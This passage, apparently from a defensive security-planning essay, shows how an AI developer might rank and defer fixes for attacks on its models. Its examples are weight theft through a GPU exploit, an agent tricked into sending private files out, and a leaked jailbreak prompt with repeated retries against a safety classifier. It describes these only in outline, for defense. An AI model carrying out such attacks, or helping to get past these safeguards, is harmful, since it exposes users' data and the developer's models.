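J never rises above third place because the classifier's false alarms cost honest users $300,000 a month. If that cost fell to $100,000 and the classifier worked just as well, J would score 3.5 in the falling-barrier case and take second place. Reducing false alarms could therefore affect J's position more than a better forecast of when the prompt will leak.

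W's position depends mainly on the hazard. The hardware move pays for itself if the hazard is above about 14% a year, and W goes ahead of S above about 39%. The hazard could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 100%, so we can't tell from the evidence whether W should be second or last. Spending $60 million on that basis alone would be hard to justify, but so would doing nothing.

### Cheap measures before full repairs

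For each of the three difficult findings, the team can soon take a smaller step that gives some protection without a full repair.

| Measure | Time needed | Cost over a year | Loss prevented | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W: run only the developer's own programs on the model's GPUs | 1 week | $2 million | $104 million | 52 |
| S: ask the user before sending private files to a new address | 1 day | $25,000 | $487,000 | 19 |
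| J: train the classifier but leave it off | 1 month | $100,000 | $390,000 | 3.9 |

These figures assume a falling barrier and that the measures for W and S each stop 90% of attacks. The cost for S includes $20,000 of users' time, if 10,000 people each approve one such transfer a month. J's measure saves money because, if the prompt became public, the developer could switch the classifier on at once instead of taking a month to train it. Together, the three measures cost about $2.1 million, while the full repairs cost $64 million.

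The cheap measures also weaken the case for the full repairs. Once the developer stops sharing the GPUs, the score for W's hardware move falls from 2.6 to 0.6. The score for redesigning S falls from 2.2 to 0.2, so on this evidence the redesign can wait until the developer next reworks the agent's memory anyway. The team should therefore score every full repair again after each cheap measure, or it would pay twice to prevent the same loss.

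The result depends on how well the cheap measures work. If reserving the GPUs stopped only half of W's attacks, the hardware move would still score about 2. The developer should have testers try to get a program onto those GPUs before relying on the 90% figure.

Monitoring can shorten the time until the developer responds, though it doesn't prevent the first attack. Once J's prompt is public, the classifier would prevent about $1.3 million of harm a month and cost $300,000 in false alarms. Noticing the leak two weeks earlier would therefore save about $500,000. Monitoring helps less with W, because it has to catch signs of preparation, such as repeated memory errors on a GPU.

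Rate limits are a suitable defense against J because it needs many retries. Suppose an attacker needs 60 attempts to get a useful answer, and the developer blocks an account for the rest of the day after 10 refused requests. The attack would then take six days or six accounts. Needing six accounts won't stop a criminal group, but the limit would stop some casual users and make the others easier to notice.

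Narrower access also helps against flaws that nobody has found yet. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* (2026), an industry guide for security leaders, recommends segmentation, which divides a network so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach the rest. It also recommends egress filtering, which limits where outgoing data can go. Both would make it harder to get weights out through W or private files out through S.

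Every interim measure needs an expiry date. A year later, an engineer under pressure to use the hardware efficiently may put other people's programs back on the GPUs without knowing that W's low rank depended on keeping them off. W's entry should therefore show two scores, one with the measure in place and one without.

### Three ways to share out the work

The simplest policy is one ranked list. If the scores are right, it prevents the most loss, and W's access measure, which scores 52, goes ahead of any common flaw that scores 10. But a team can measure *r* for K and has to guess it for W. An engineer defending the order to a manager will find it easier to point to attacks in the logs than to an estimated hazard. Engineers tend to lose arguments that rest on such guesses, so a team can drift back to ranking by current attacks even if its list is supposed to account for the falling barrier.

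A second policy reserves part of the team's time for attacks nobody has seen yet. Suppose a team has 100 working days a month. Flaws like K take 80 of them on average, ranging from 60 in a quiet month to 100 in a busy one. With a single list, the team has no time for anything else in a busy month. If it reserves 15 days, 15 days' worth of common fixes have to wait until the following month. If each day of that work would have prevented $5,000 of loss, the delay costs $75,000.

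That cost is small if the reserve gets W's access measure finished, because the measure prevents an average of $8.7 million of loss a month over its first year. The case for the reserve doesn't depend on a precise forecast, since the measure would still prevent $87,000 of loss a month even if the estimate for W were a hundred times too high.

The reserve can easily be too large. If the team set aside 30 days, it would have 70 left for work that takes 80, and the backlog of common flaws would grow by 10 days' work every month. After a year, the team would be 120 working days behind on flaws that attackers are using. To reserve more than its average spare time, 20 days in this example, without falling behind, the team would have to hire more people or automate some of the work.

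The Cloud Security Alliance also recommends paying for reserve capacity, but as spare staff to handle surges of new flaws without exhausting the existing team. This reserve and the one for long repairs need separate budgets, because a surge will otherwise use up the time meant for repairs.

The third policy is a maximum age for deferred findings, so that the team doesn't forget them. *The vulnerability that gets you is eight months old* (Heaton, 2026) measured how long 1,732 flaws in KEV took to go from publication to confirmed exploitation. The median was 242 days, 45% took more than a year, and a quarter took more than 1,348 days. These figures overstate how long attackers waited, because a KEV listing can come long after the first attack.

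CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) suggests much faster attacks. The security company tracked 332 exploited flaws from late 2024 to mid-2026, and attackers used 36% of them within a day of publication and 85% within 30 days. But a study that covers less than two years will miss most of the flaws that attackers take years to use. Both sets of figures can be roughly right, because attackers use many flaws almost immediately and others years later. A team therefore can't assume that a finding is safe just because attackers haven't used it for a year.

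A maximum age could be a deadline for fixing a finding or only for scoring it again. Requiring a new score makes more sense, because attackers will never use most of the deferred flaws and fixing them all would take far longer. If the team defers 400 findings a year and an average fix takes three days, fixing all of them takes 1,200 working days. Scoring them all again, at about 15 minutes each, takes 100 hours.

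The age limit should be shorter for findings that take longer to repair. Open-weight models trail closed ones by only months, so a yearly review could miss the whole period in which a difficult attack becomes widely available. A team might review a finding every 90 days if its repair would take more than a month, and every six months otherwise.

The three policies work best together because each makes up for a weakness in the others. The team can spend most of its time working through the ranked list and use the reserve for the highest-scoring difficult findings on that list. The age limit keeps their scores recent. If a team can add only one policy to its ranked list, the review takes less effort than the reserve, but it achieves little when nobody has time to act on the new scores.

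### Events that force a new score

The team should score a finding again before its review date if something has clearly changed. It can agree in advance which events require a new score and who watches for each one.

| Event | What to estimate again | Owner | New score due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone publishes the recipe | The attack rate, as if the secret were gone | Person who handles outside reports | Next working day |
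| A working tool appears | The attack rate for people without special skill | Head of the team that tests attacks | Within 2 working days |
| An open-weight model can do the hard step | The number of people who could now attack | Head of model testing | Within a week of the model's release |
| The measured cost of the attack falls by half | The doubling time | Head of model testing | Within a week of the test |
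| Attackers use it against anyone | The current attack rate, then the whole score | Head of incident response | The same day |

In a real queue, each owner should be a named person with a deputy, because a job title can stay vacant for months. The owner has to score the flaw again and record the reason for the new score, but doesn't have to fix the flaw.

A published recipe can be a patch as well as a paper or blog post. The Cloud Security Alliance calls each patch an "exploit blueprint" and expects AI to speed up finding a flaw from its fix. If S exists in two products, releasing the fix for one should trigger a new score for the other on the same day.

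The working-tool event may already have happened for W, because the GPUThor exploit code was due to be released on November 15, 2026. A developer with W in its queue should check whether the code is available and, if so, test it on the GPUs that hold its best model. If the code fails on the type of memory in those GPUs, W's score may hardly change, and the developer should record that result too.

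Moody's expects the obstacles to fully autonomous attacks to be temporary. According to Poireault, its analysts name two, high computing costs and limited access to the strongest models. The two events in the table that concern model testing correspond to these obstacles. An open-weight model removes the limit on access, while a drop in measured cost shows that computing is less of a barrier.

To measure that cost, the team can give the same task to the best available agents every quarter. For S, the task would be to complete all three steps against a test copy of the product, starting from the same description each time. The cost should include failed attempts, so if an agent costs $500 per attempt and succeeds once in 40 attempts, a success costs about $20,000.

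Suppose the cost for S is $20,000 in December 2026 and $5,000 in June 2027. It has halved every three months, faster than either doubling time used for S in the ranking implies. That is a good reason to score S again with the pessimistic figures or worse, but it doesn't prove that attacks have become four times as frequent.

The last event, a first attack, should count even if the victim is another company. An attack on a competitor's agent through a similar flaw shows that someone has the skill and the motive. It may also be the only warning a developer gets for a finding like W.

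Each deferred finding also needs its own rescoring date, in case none of these events happens or nobody notices one. In the example queue, the developer might set January 15, 2027 for W, because the GPUThor code may have changed W's score, and March 1 for S. The developer should rescore J before releasing its next model or on March 1, whichever comes first.

Rescoring should be able to lower scores as well as raise them, because a process that only raises them will eventually give the whole backlog top priority. J's score should fall if open-weight models match the capabilities it unlocks, and S's should fall if customers stop using the memory feature behind it.

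### Signs that the queue is failing

A missed review date is the easiest sign to spot. Each month, the team can count the deferred findings whose date has passed without a new score. A few late reviews are normal, but if the same findings are late three months in a row, the reserve is probably too small or has gone to other work. Even when reviews happen on time, if 50 difficult findings all keep exactly the same score through a year of rapid progress in AI, someone is probably copying the old scores forward.

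Another sign is that most of the queue is marked urgent. KBY Technologies counts 628 Microsoft flaws rated critical in the first eleven months of 2026, about 30 times as many as Microsoft marked as exploited. A team that treated every critical rating as an emergency would have had almost two a day from Microsoft alone. The Cloud Security Alliance asks whether a company's leaders have a working definition of urgency, and warns, "If everything is a crisis, nothing is urgent." A practical limit on urgent findings is the number the team can fix within its own deadline. If it promises to fix them in three days and can finish eight in that time, a list of 30 needs a second ranking.

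An analyst worried about future attacks can make almost any finding look urgent by assuming that AI will soon remove every part of the skill barrier. Requiring the analyst to write down which parts will disappear, and when, makes that assumption easier to challenge.

A team can also spend too much time on difficult attacks and leave common flaws open longer. To catch this, it should track how long it takes to fix flaws that attackers are already using, before and after it sets up the reserve. If the median rises from 5 days to 20, the reserve is probably taking too much time from those fixes. Moody's median of 87 days is a poor target for a developer fixing its own servers, because it describes what organizations do, not what is safe.

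Attacks and near misses are the best test of the queue, though most teams will have too few to calculate a reliable success rate. After each one, the team can look up where the flaw ranked a month earlier and why. If it ranked low because someone had judged the attack too difficult, the team should find out which part of the barrier failed and check every other finding that relied on the same part.
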